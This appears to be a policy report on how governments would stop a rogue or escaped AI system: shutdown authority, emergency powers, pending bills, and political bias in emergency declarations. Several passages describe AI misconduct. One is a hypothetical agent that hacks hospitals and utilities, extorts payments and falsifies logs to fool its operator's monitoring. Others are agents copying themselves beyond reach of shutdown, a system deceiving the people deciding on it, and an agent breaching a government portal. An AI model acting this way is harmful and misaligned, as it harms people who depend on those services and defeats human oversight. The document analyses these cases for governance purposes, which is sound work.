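*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that if the government decided tomorrow to stop an escaped AI system by cutting its electricity, neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law.

One account describes six steps for stopping an AI system, each costlier and less precise than the one before. The developer or the firm using the model monitors it. Either of them or a cloud provider can cut its network connections and cancel its passwords, and the developer can shut down the model. If that fails, the data centre's operator can close the site, internet companies can cut it off, and finally a utility can disconnect it from the grid. Government has a role only in the last step, although a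 court could order the data centre's operator to act earlier.

In one example, a medium-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it into an agent for commercial cyber work and runs it on leased servers. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and demands payments disguised as consulting fees. It feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer has no control over the adapted agent. An official who wanted to intervene would need to find the servers and then someone with the right to switch them off.

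Colgan and colleagues think the courts are the realistic way to compel a shutdown. Even a valid order to cut the power might fail, since backup generators and batteries kept data centres running in two recent cases when they lost their grid connection. One failure they list is that people may not agree fast enough that the system is out of control. A capable system could make this worse by deceiving the people who have to decide.

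They exclude agents that can copy themselves to new machines faster than officials can find them. Cutting the power at one site would probably achieve little against such agents.

### United Kingdom

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models and advises ministers, and like its American counterpart it depends largely on companies' cooperation. The National Cyber Security Centre rates cyberattacks. In other emergencies, the type of problem determines which department leads. The health department would lead if sixty hospitals had to work from paper, and the transport department if air traffic control failed. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates across government, has to decide who leads when no department is an obvious choice, as might happen if a model copied itself to rented servers.

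A serious emergency goes to COBR, the ministers' crisis committee. Cabinet Office officials normally arrange this with the prime minister's office and the lead department. COBR can meet within hours, without any legal threshold being met. It has no legal powers of its own, so its decisions take effect through the ministers and agencies that attend.

#### The Civil Contingencies Act

If ordinary law is not enough, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows emergency regulations. Three conditions must hold:

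- an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur;
- the regulations are necessary to prevent, control or reduce some part of it;
- the need is urgent, because existing law would be too slow or might not work well enough.

Under the Act, an emergency is an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security in the country or one of its regions. The Act's list of what can damage human welfare includes deaths, the loss of energy or communications, and the disruption of health services. If most of the sixty hospitals were in one region, the situation could plausibly meet this test on Monday, before any patient came to harm. The cause does not matter, so nobody would need to decide whether the fault was a cyber incident.

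The third condition is harder to meet, because the health service can stop using a product without emergency powers and the software firm will usually want to help. The Act becomes relevant if, for example, a British data centre refuses to switch off servers running an escaped model. Emergency regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could, including taking control of property, but they would have little effect on a developer or data centre abroad.

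The king makes emergency regulations on ministers' advice, or a senior minister can make them if waiting for the king would cause serious damage. Whoever makes them must describe the emergency and declare that the conditions are met and the measures are proportionate. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. This resembles the design in which an official has to publish reasons, except that here the reasons are for acting.

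No government used these powers in the Act's first twenty years. During the COVID-19 pandemic, ministers relied on public health law and a new Act instead, which suggests they would look for other powers in an AI emergency too.

#### The October announcement on AI agents

On 12 October the government announced that the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute were working on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that such an incident could spread faster and more widely than the ones governments are organised to handle, and that Britain would need new expertise.

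The government will also look at how to identify and report near misses, and at strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI risks, including a loss of control. It still has to work out the details with Parliament, technical experts and the operators who would have to apply them. The announcement names two technical bodies to study the response, but it does not name a lead department or specify who would take an incident to COBR. Deciding both in advance would save time during an incident.

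### European Union

The EU has the strongest technical body of the four, the AI Office, which can demand documents and evaluate a general-purpose model itself. The Commission, which the AI Office is part of, can ask a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model, or withdraw it from the European market, and can fine a provider that does not comply. A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU.

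These are product regulation powers, and they work slowly. The Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies in December, more than four months after the Hugging Face break-in. The powers also do little to help ministries coordinate.

That job falls to the crisis arrangements for cyberattacks. EU-CyCLONe, the network of national officials who manage cyber crises, compares what countries are seeing, assesses the impact and prepares options for political leaders, but it cannot give orders. In June 2025 the Council, where national ministers meet, adopted a new cyber crisis blueprint that sets out how this network works with technical teams below it and politicians above it. The blueprint is a recommendation and creates no new powers.

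The EU's top-level crisis mechanism is the Council's Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR). The country holding the Council's rotating presidency (Ireland until the end of December 2026, then Lithuania) decides whether to activate it fully, and other member states can request full activation. IPCR also has a lighter mode for sharing information, which the presidency activated for COVID-19 in late January 2020, followed by the full arrangements in early March. IPCR covers crises of any kind, so the presidency could activate it for an AI emergency that doesn't qualify as a cyberattack.

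The weak point is the link between the AI Office and these networks. If pharmacies in Spain and hospitals in Poland both reported trouble with the same model, the AI Office might be the first to see the connection, but the AI Act gives it no explicit duty to alert EU-CyCLONe or the presidency. The Commission takes part in both structures and could pass on the warning if its departments share the information.

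The decision to close a data centre or declare a state of emergency remains with national governments, because the EU treaties leave national security to them. In a cross-border crisis, each of the 27 member states would need the legal power and the will to act.

### Australia and the Medicare portal

In Australia, each hazard has its own lead minister. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, takes reports of cyber incidents around the clock and rates their severity. The National Cyber Security Coordinator brings departments together for large incidents. For the most serious events, the Governor-General can declare a national emergency on the prime minister's advice, under a law Parliament passed after the 2019–20 bushfires. In 2026, an incident involving an AI agent did not reach any of these people for months.

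In June, an OpenAI agent breached a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of the breach in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Fischer and Presta reported that OpenAI had waited a month and then written to a public inbox.

The government learned of the breach about three months after it happened. OpenAI's decision to wait caused one month of that delay. The rest passed before OpenAI noticed what its agent had done, or after OpenAI sent its message but before anyone understood it.

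The chain failed at nearly every step:

| Step | What should have happened | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Either OpenAI or the portal's operators notice the agent | OpenAI found the breach, some time after it occurred |
| Report | A call to the Australian Signals Directorate | An email to a public inbox, a month later |
| Rating | A duty officer judges how serious it is | Nobody with that job knew about it |
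| Convening | The lead minister hears within hours | Ministers learned in September |

An agency's public inbox receives complaints, billing questions and spam. The clerk who opened this email would have had to recognise an AI incident unlike any the office had handled, and then work out whom to tell.

The law did not help much either. Australian rules require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, but it could not report one it did not know about. Prosecution would also be difficult. Fischer and Presta point out that the main American hacking law requires proof of intentional unauthorised access, and that no clearly responsible party can be identified when a system acts by itself.

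Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Both judgements are reasonable. The breach would rate near the bottom of any harm scale and would never have justified declaring an emergency. But an AI agent had entered a government system, and the government had no chance over the winter to check its other systems for the same agent. By November, according to Information Age, the government was planning a crackdown on AI companies, although OpenAI had apologised.

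Australia could publish one telephone number for AI incidents, staff it day and night, and give the duty officer a list of ministers to call. This would be cheap, and it would have removed much of the delay. Developers could then no longer claim that they did not know whom to contact. Preventing a delay like the month OpenAI spent finishing its own inquiry would also require a reporting deadline.

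### The shutdown proposals of November 2026

Within two days in November, California's governor and three members of Congress proposed giving officials explicit power to stop a dangerous model. Other bills had been before Congress since July.

#### California

In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a study of whether California could require a "kill switch" for frontier models, with independent organisations regularly checking that it works (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). The study was also to consider widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include recent losses of control, which would close the gap that left the Hugging Face break-in outside SB 53.

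California's Government Operations Agency wrote the report, released on 18 November, after consulting four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), its recommendations would let the state order an immediate shutdown "in an emergency" and require companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

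The announcement does not define an emergency, name the official who would give the order or describe an appeal. The legislature would have to decide these points. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation from January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). California's governor can already proclaim a state of emergency, and state law lists cyberterrorism among the causes. A new statute would mainly settle whether the state can shut down a model in cases that don't involve terrorism.

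#### Congress

On 19 November Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The sponsors promise due process and would let states adopt stronger rules. They were still taking comments on the text.

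The FRONTIER Act, which appeared in July, is far more specific. Its backers updated it in November, and according to Bureau of AI the new version would add an Office of AI Security and penalties connected with near misses. The summary of the July version from Rep. Trahan (2026) sets out the emergency procedure in some detail:

- A cabinet secretary can issue an order against a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.
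- The developer can ask for a fast administrative hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order.
- After that, the developer can go to the federal district court in Washington and then to the appeals court there.
- Congress receives every order, and a report on the use of the power every six months.
- A company that disobeys faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations are crimes.

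| | California's recommendations | SAFE AI Act outline | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An emergency, undefined | A serious and immediate danger | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Who decides | The state | Not named in the announcement | A cabinet secretary |
| Review | None described | Due process, without details | Hearing, two courts and reports to Congress |
| Status | Needs a bill, promised from January | Text still in preparation | Bill, since updated |

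Of the three, only the FRONTIER Act has a trigger that a court could test. The bill text from Rep. Trahan defines catastrophic risk partly by a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, the same figure as in SB 53. That still leaves room for argument. In the hospital case, a week without dialysis across a whole region might put more than 50 people in danger, but one night probably would not. The secretary would have to estimate the danger before any patient had been hurt, then defend that estimate at a hearing.

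The July version would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The president could no longer stretch the Defense Production Act for that purpose, and a developer would always get a hearing. But officials might have less room to act than they do now in an emergency that falls just outside the definition.

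The July version would also bar states from imposing new substantive duties on developers over catastrophic risks from frontier AI. That might block California's shutdown power before the state had used it. The November update reportedly sets a federal minimum for state laws instead, which may remove that conflict.

A separate bill, which Rep. Ted Lieu introduced in July after the Hugging Face break-in, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The government could also restrict a risky model instead of stopping it, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026). This option is useful when hospitals depend on the model. For example, an order to restore the previous version of the faulty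 scheduling model, rather than shut it down, would have avoided keeping all sixty hospitals on paper.

#### Two objections

Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers have left dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. The objection is strong against the two November outlines and weaker against the FRONTIER Act. In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, published the same week, Ilya Somin (2026), a law professor who has long criticised presidential emergency powers, urged Congress to start restricting them. A narrow AI statute that provides for a hearing could also serve his purpose, provided it replaces vaguer powers instead of just adding to them.

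On more practical grounds, Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it. California's plan would partly address this by requiring companies to prove in advance that their shutdown protocols work. But a developer can shut down only the copies it controls, and the firm in Colgan and colleagues' example ran its own.

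### Should the technical body declare, advise or force a meeting?

The table shows who would take each step in the four systems if ordinary law were not enough to handle an AI incident.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | CISA, for cyber incidents | National Cyber Security Centre, for cyberattacks | National authorities and the AI Office, under the AI Act; EU-CyCLONe, for cyber incidents | Australian Signals Directorate, for cyber incidents |
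| Convene | White House committees, or two agencies together | Cabinet Office and the prime minister's office | EU-CyCLONe for officials; Council presidency for politicians | Cyber coordinator or lead minister |
| Declare | President | Ministers, by making emergency regulations | No general EU declaration; national governments | Governor-General, on the prime minister's advice |
| Order a developer to act | President, by stretching older laws | Ministers, under those regulations | Commission, as a regulator | No clear general power |

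Outside the EU, none of the bodies in the first row is responsible for rating AI incidents that are not cyber incidents. The testing institutes could take on this role, but how much power should come with it is an open question.

If the institute's rating were itself the declaration, the response could start as soon as its experts were convinced. Nuclear plants work this way, since the shift staff who read the instruments also declare the emergency. But the American and British institutes see unreleased models largely because companies let them, so a company might be slower to share a worrying test result with testers who could put the country on an emergency footing that afternoon. Model testers also have no particular skill in judging whether a region's hospitals can manage with paper records for another day, and that judgement may matter more than anything about the model.

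An institute that only advises keeps the companies' trust more easily, and a politician who answers to voters decides whether to activate crisis mode. The World Health Organization works roughly like this. In July 2022 its expert committee could not agree on whether mpox was an international emergency, and the Director-General declared one anyway. The arrangement worked because the committee was already sitting and the Director-General had to hear its advice. An adviser without a guaranteed hearing is in a weaker position.

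The institute could instead have the right to make senior officials meet within, say, three hours, though the officials would still decide what to do. The American cyber rules already give a similar right to two agencies acting together. A needless meeting would do little damage, so the institute could call one even when the probability of harm is fairly low. Companies would have less to fear from a confidential meeting than from a declaration.

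A direct line to the crisis centre also makes a warning less likely to get lost. Suppose a warning must go through four offices, each of which passes it on nine times out of ten. It reaches ministers about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). If the institute can also call the crisis centre directly, and that call works nine times out of ten, at least one of the two warnings gets through about 97% of the time. This assumes that the routes fail independently, which would not be true if both depended on the same late report from a developer.

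The right to force a meeting looks like the best of the three for most countries, and it would need little or no new law. The cyber agency and the lead department should have it as well, since hospital managers may see the harm before anyone suspects the model. The right would achieve little if a minister could let the meeting end without a decision, so the rules could require the chair to record one and name a lead before the meeting closes. They could also name a deputy to act when the chair can't be reached.

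## Political reasons to delay, play down or inflate a declaration

The right to force a meeting ensures that senior officials hear a warning, but they may still have private reasons to respond badly. Some gain if the government declares an AI emergency late or describes it as minor. Others gain by exaggerating an emergency or inventing one.

Officials are tempted to delay a declaration because the problem may go away, and because they will be blamed if they frighten the public over nothing. Declaring an emergency also invites questions about who let it happen. A government that has promoted its AI industry may not want to call a leading company's product a national danger. The company's lawyers worry about liability, a concern the White House task force reportedly tried to ease, and the company may prefer to finish its own inquiry first, as OpenAI did over the Medicare portal.

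Exaggerating an incident can let a minister be seen to act, win an agency a larger budget, and give a government powers it lacks under ordinary law. It can also advance a policy that someone already wanted. According to Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), rapid progress on global AI rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis. If so, supporters of a treaty have a reason to call an event a crisis, and opponents have a reason to deny that it is one.

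The same event can give a government reason to play down a declaration or inflate it, depending on who bought the system. Suppose the software fails in sixty hospitals three weeks before an election. The health minister will be tempted to call the failure a teething problem if they bought the software themselves, but may treat it as a national emergency if the previous government did.

### Disaster declarations and American elections

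The best measurements of this kind of bias come from American disaster declarations. Presidents have made hundreds of them and have wide discretion over each.

Garrett and Sobel (2002), in *The political economy of FEMA disaster payments*, found that from 1991 to 1999, states that mattered politically to the president received disaster declarations at a higher rate, and states with members on the congressional committees that oversee FEMA received more money. They estimated that nearly half of all disaster relief was explained by politics rather than need.

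That estimate depends on how well the models measure need. Florida, for example, gets many hurricanes and was a closely contested state. If a model understates hurricane damage, some of the aid that Florida needed will look like a political favour.

Reeves (2011) found in *Political disaster* that from 1981 to 2004 a highly competitive US state could expect about twice as many presidential disaster declarations as an uncompetitive one. The pattern dates from the Stafford Act of 1988, which gave presidents more discretion. This timing is stronger evidence than a simple correlation, because states did not become more disaster-prone when the law changed. Voters also rewarded presidents, who could expect a single declaration to gain them more than one percentage point in a statewide contest, enough to decide a close state.

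In Harvard Magazine's *The Politics of Disaster*, Reeves called actual need the best predictor of a presidential disaster declaration and said that politics mattered in marginal cases, such as a 1994 freeze in Michigan that brought less than $6 million in aid.

Later research mostly points the same way:

- *The Political Economy of FEMA* covers the period after FEMA joined the Department of Homeland Security and before Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Politically important states still received more declarations, but the advantage for states on the oversight committees had gone.
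- Kriner and Reeves (2015), in *Presidential Particularism in Disaster Declarations and Military Base Closures*, found strong evidence that President Obama favoured both swing states and his party's core states in 2012.
- Farkas and Kim (2025), in *Bureaucracy and Political Bias*, compared FEMA's records with models of actual flooding. A county's political alignment with the president affected the judgement of FEMA's own staff, by 4 percentage points for each standard deviation. Nobody needs to give an order for this to happen.

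In a doctoral thesis that used new data to reconcile earlier results, Williamson (2017) instead concluded that presidents do not consider electoral value when they provide relief.

Governors' requests might explain part of the disagreement. Gasper and Reeves (2010) argue in *Governors as Opportunists* that governors use their state's electoral importance when they ask for a declaration. If governors of swing states ask more often, those states will receive more declarations even from a president who treats every request alike. The remedy would then be to check requests as well as decisions.

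Bias in either direction does harm. Arora, Khaitan and Tran (2026) estimate in *Do Politics Shape Economic Recovery through Federal Disaster Assistance?* that each extra dollar of disaster aid adds $1.79 to $1.98 to the local economy in the following year. Their method uses counties' vote margins to predict aid, so it works only if politics influences who gets the money.

None of this shows why President Trump refused aid to four Democratic-led states in July 2026, but it makes it reasonable for critics to suspect political motives. FEMA starts from repair estimates, which settle the clear cases. Without a comparable measure of how dangerous a model is, most AI events would be marginal cases, where Reeves thinks politics matters most.

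### The World Health Organization's timing

A WHO declaration does not win votes, but it can cost the affected countries trade and tourism. The WHO depends on those countries for access and information. Its record includes two very long delays:

| Outbreak | First official announcement | Emergency declared | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ebola in West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 |
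| Ebola in the Democratic Republic of Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 |

Nearly a thousand people had died of Ebola by the time the WHO declared an emergency in 2014. Internal emails that the Associated Press published in 2015 show that in early June 2014, WHO staff had discussed making the declaration. They worried that it could anger the African governments involved, harm their mining industries and interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca. An independent panel under Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam, called the delay unjustifiable.

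The fear of economic harm was realistic, since the same panel found that nearly a quarter of the WHO's member states imposed travel bans or other measures the WHO had not recommended. Earlier criticism may also have made officials cautious. After the 2009 influenza pandemic proved milder than many had feared, critics accused the WHO of exaggerating it to benefit drug companies, although a review committee found no evidence of commercial influence.

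In 2018 and 2019 the expert committee itself caused the delay by advising against a declaration three times. In June 2019 its acting chair explained that the countries had little to gain from one and potentially a lot to lose. That may have been a sensible judgement about the consequences of a declaration, but the legal question was whether the outbreak was an emergency.

The WHO was faster with COVID-19, though the committee was split when it first met on 22 and 23 January. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, concluded in 2021 that the outbreak probably met the criteria by that first meeting, about a week before the declaration. The panel was more critical of the many governments that waited through February to see what would happen. The declaration did not oblige them to act, which limited what declaring promptly could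 achieve.

Governments also delay reporting outbreaks to the WHO. In *Concealing Disease* (2019), the political scientist Catherine Worsnop analysed how quickly countries reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014. Worsnop found that unwillingness to report caused delays, in addition to the usual explanation that poor countries lack laboratories and trained staff, so better surveillance alone would not remove them. The same probably applies to AI companies, since better monitoring would help a developer find out sooner what its agents have done but would not make it more willing to tell the government.

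### Raising the alarm before a vote

Officials can also face pressure to raise an alert. On 30 October 2004, three days before the US presidential election and a day after the release of a new video by Osama bin Laden, senior officials discussed raising the colour-coded terrorism alert. Tom Ridge, the first US Secretary of Homeland Security, recalls in his memoir *The Test of Our Times* (2009) that Attorney General John Ashcroft strongly urged an increase and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld supported him. Ridge saw no intelligence to justify it and wondered whether the motive was security or politics. The alert level did not change.

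This account is one participant's memory, five years later. Frances Townsend, then the president's homeland security adviser, denied that politics had played any part, and Ridge said after publication that he had not meant to accuse his colleagues of playing politics. A video from bin Laden just before an election was also a fair reason to discuss the alert. Because the system had no thresholds, neither side could point to a condition that the threat did or did not meet.

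Government terror warnings may have benefited the president politically, however. The sociologist Robb Willer compared the warnings with Gallup polls from 2001 to 2004 and found that a warning was followed by a rise of about 2.75 percentage points in President Bush's approval rating. This does not show that anyone issued a warning to raise his approval.

### How governments use emergency powers

In *Emergencies: On the misuse of government powers* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt examined natural disasters in countries with different emergency powers. For disasters of similar severity, more people died where the constitution gave the executive greater advantages during an emergency. Where governments could declare an emergency more easily, basic rights suffered more afterwards. Bjørnskov and Voigt had not expected the result on deaths, and they think the most likely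 explanation is that some governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power instead of concentrating on the rescue.

The comparison cannot fully rule out that countries with strong constitutional emergency powers differ in other ways that also increase deaths. But it does not support the common assumption that more power produces a better response.

An earlier study by the same two economists, on terrorism in 79 countries, found that governments were less likely to declare a state of emergency in an election year. The American findings point the other way, perhaps because a disaster declaration brings voters money, whereas a state of emergency usually brings restrictions. Declaring an AI emergency could do either, so before an election a government might readily declare one that compensates sixty hospitals but hesitate over one that switches off a chatbot used by half the electorate.

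The study also found more repression after declarations, and more terrorist attacks in countries already under an emergency. The second result may arise partly because governments are more likely to declare emergencies where they expect further attacks.

American national emergencies show how such powers become permanent. The 1976 law requires each house of Congress to consider every six months whether to end an emergency, but for decades neither did. In 2019 Congress voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed the resolution. Ending an emergency against the president's wishes therefore takes a two-thirds vote in both houses, but the president can renew one by issuing a notice.

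### PHP2Shell

In October 2026, governments had to decide how strongly to warn the public about PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the software that runs about 70% of websites. Researchers had found the flaws with help from AI models. Attackers could use them to take control of a web server.

#### The first week

A community of contributors, not a company, maintains PHP. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *PHP security flaws force a global reckoning over website shutdowns* (2026), the maintainers saw early signs of one flaw in 2024, but nobody had shown a practical attack, and they could not agree on a fix. The PHP Foundation, which pays some of the developers, later called the delay "a structural failure". Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, attributed the delay to long-standing technical debt.

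Details leaked on 20 October, and the maintainers published fixes on 21 October, a day earlier than planned. *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026) reported that organisations had taken hundreds of sites offline, including some government ones. The Dutch government suspended DigiD, the login that residents use for public services. Japanese banks and airlines stopped some services.

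Officials initially doubted that the attacks worked. Constantin (2026) reported on 22 October in *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* that Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, had counted millions of attempts. German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded, and CISA had seen no exploitation when it issued its first alert. But New Zealand's cyber agency was already aware of active exploitation, according to Walker (2026) in *Widespread web vulnerability exposed*.

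Exploitation was confirmed within days. On 24 October attackers succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had set up to record them. On 26 October CISA listed both flaws as exploited and gave federal agencies until 29 October to install the fixes (Kelly, 2026, *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*). CISA's entries named no victims and gave no evidence for the decision (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*).

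The most serious claim came from Dream, an Israeli security company, which reported that a suspected Chinese attacker had broken into 24 firewalls, mostly on 23 and 24 October, and had then concentrated on a network affiliated with the US government. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, added that another company, GreyNoise, had seen at least six successful attacks. CISA declined to comment on Dream's report, so Dream is still the only source for the reported government breach.

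#### Was it an overreaction?

The case that the response was an overreaction is that the expected wave of break-ins did not come. By 26 October researchers had found no reliable attack that worked on large numbers of sites, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Thomas Caspers, the vice-president of Germany's cyber agency, said planners had expected attackers to move much faster. Other countries shut down less than the Netherlands did. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether it had been a real emergency or mass hysteria.

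Defenders of the shutdowns can reply that officials did not know this on 21 October. Attackers had started probing by 17 October, and any site that could not install the fix at once was exposed. The shutdowns may also look unnecessary now partly because they prevented some break-ins.

The old websites allow a rough check of that last argument. Greig quoted a researcher who estimated that about half of PHP sites ran versions too old for the standard fixes, and many of these presumably stayed online unprotected. If mass attacks had been ready, those sites should have been compromised first. The shutdowns therefore probably prevented little harm to ordinary websites in the first week.

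The case for a shutdown is stronger for important government services, because a skilled attacker will put more effort into them. The attacker that Dream described found about 19,000 firewalls, cut the list to 240 and then worked mainly on the government ones. A shutdown can also be worthwhile when a break-in is unlikely. Suppose closing a national login service for a day costs €2 million, and would prevent a net loss of €198 million if a break-in were coming. By the rule for needless activations, closing it is worthwhile if the probability of a break-in is above 1%. The Dutch decision on DigiD is therefore easier to defend than advice to close every site.

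#### Who had a reason to shade the facts

There is no public evidence that officials played the danger down for political reasons. CISA changed its position five days after its first alert, as better evidence appeared. Security companies gain customers from alarm, and one overstated its evidence. On 23 October Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, linked PHP2Shell to an attack on a European government agency. It withdrew the claim two days later because it could not confirm how the attackers had got in.

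Bert Hubert, a Dutch security expert, told the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that policymakers take a threat seriously only when they see it in the news. He credited the quick Dutch response partly to good contacts between specialists and journalists. Relying on press coverage worked for a flaw that affected most of the web and had a memorable name, but it would work badly for harm that builds up slowly and that no journalist has noticed, such as missed dialysis appointments.

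Earlier in the year, the chair of the Japan Bankers Association said that banks might suspend services such as cash machines to protect customers from AI-assisted attacks (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan bank lobby warns of potential service disruptions*). An official who warns of a suspension in advance risks less blame for it, because customers are less likely to see it as proof of a break-in.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

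#### Protection for people who report

Protection from punishment for people who report incidents has the most direct evidence. Denmark made reporting by air traffic controllers confidential and free of punishment in 2001. Peter Nørbjerg of Naviair, the country's air traffic control company, wrote that the number of reports rose from 15 in the year before to 980 in the first year after. An increase of that size is hard to explain by chance, but the law also made reporting compulsory, so the increase cannot be credited to protection alone. More reports also do not by themselves prove that flying became safer.

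Protection for people who report problems matters for AI because the first person to notice a problem is often junior. On 3 January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the new illness. A hospital clerk or a laboratory engineer needs protection from an employer as well as from the state. Immunity for the company is a separate matter, and could go too far if it covered liability for the harm as well as for reporting it.

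#### Independent advice, made public

The evidence comes from another field, budget forecasting. The economist Jeffrey Frankel compared official forecasts with results in 33 countries and found that governments were too optimistic, by an average of 1.5% of GDP three years ahead. Chile, where panels of outside experts supply the key assumptions, avoided the problem. But Chile's finance ministry has to use the panels' figures, while ministers are usually free to ignore an adviser on emergencies.

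The WHO's committee shows that outside experts can share the politicians' worries. Advisers on AI could answer two questions separately, first whether the event meets the conditions for an emergency, and then whether declaring one would help. Ministers could still decline to act if the advisers found that the conditions were met, but they could not present a decision made for trade reasons as a finding about the level of danger.

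#### Expiry dates

The American emergencies show that an expiry date achieves little when the president controls the renewal. Britain's requirement for a vote in Parliament is a better design, but there is no record of its use to judge it by. Expiry dates also do nothing about delay, because they apply only after an emergency has been declared.

#### Review afterwards

Reviews of late declarations have a mixed record. After the Stocking panel's criticism in 2015, the WHO took 350 days to declare an emergency over the next large Ebola epidemic, then 30 days over COVID-19. The panel on COVID-19 did establish a date by which the WHO should have declared the emergency, so later officials can compare their own timing with it. PHP's maintainers have begun deciding on security fixes by majority, so a few objectors can no longer stall them, but it is too early to know whether this will work.

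Reviews should cover decisions not to declare an incident as well as declarations. If inspectors study only declarations, they will find the false alarms but miss the emergencies that officials ignored, and officials will learn to declare less often. A simple precaution is to have someone else re-rate a random sample of the events that officials rated as minor.

#### Published reasons

Requiring officials to publish their reasons is the easiest remedy to adopt, but it has the least evidence behind it. The WHO published its committee's disagreement in January 2020, and most governments did not respond any faster. Researchers have not shown that officials who must explain themselves make decisions that are less political, but nobody can test this without the published reasons. Presidents did not have to explain their declarations, so economists had to infer their motives from decades of election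 results. CISA gave no reasons with its listing, so outsiders could not judge whether it had come late.
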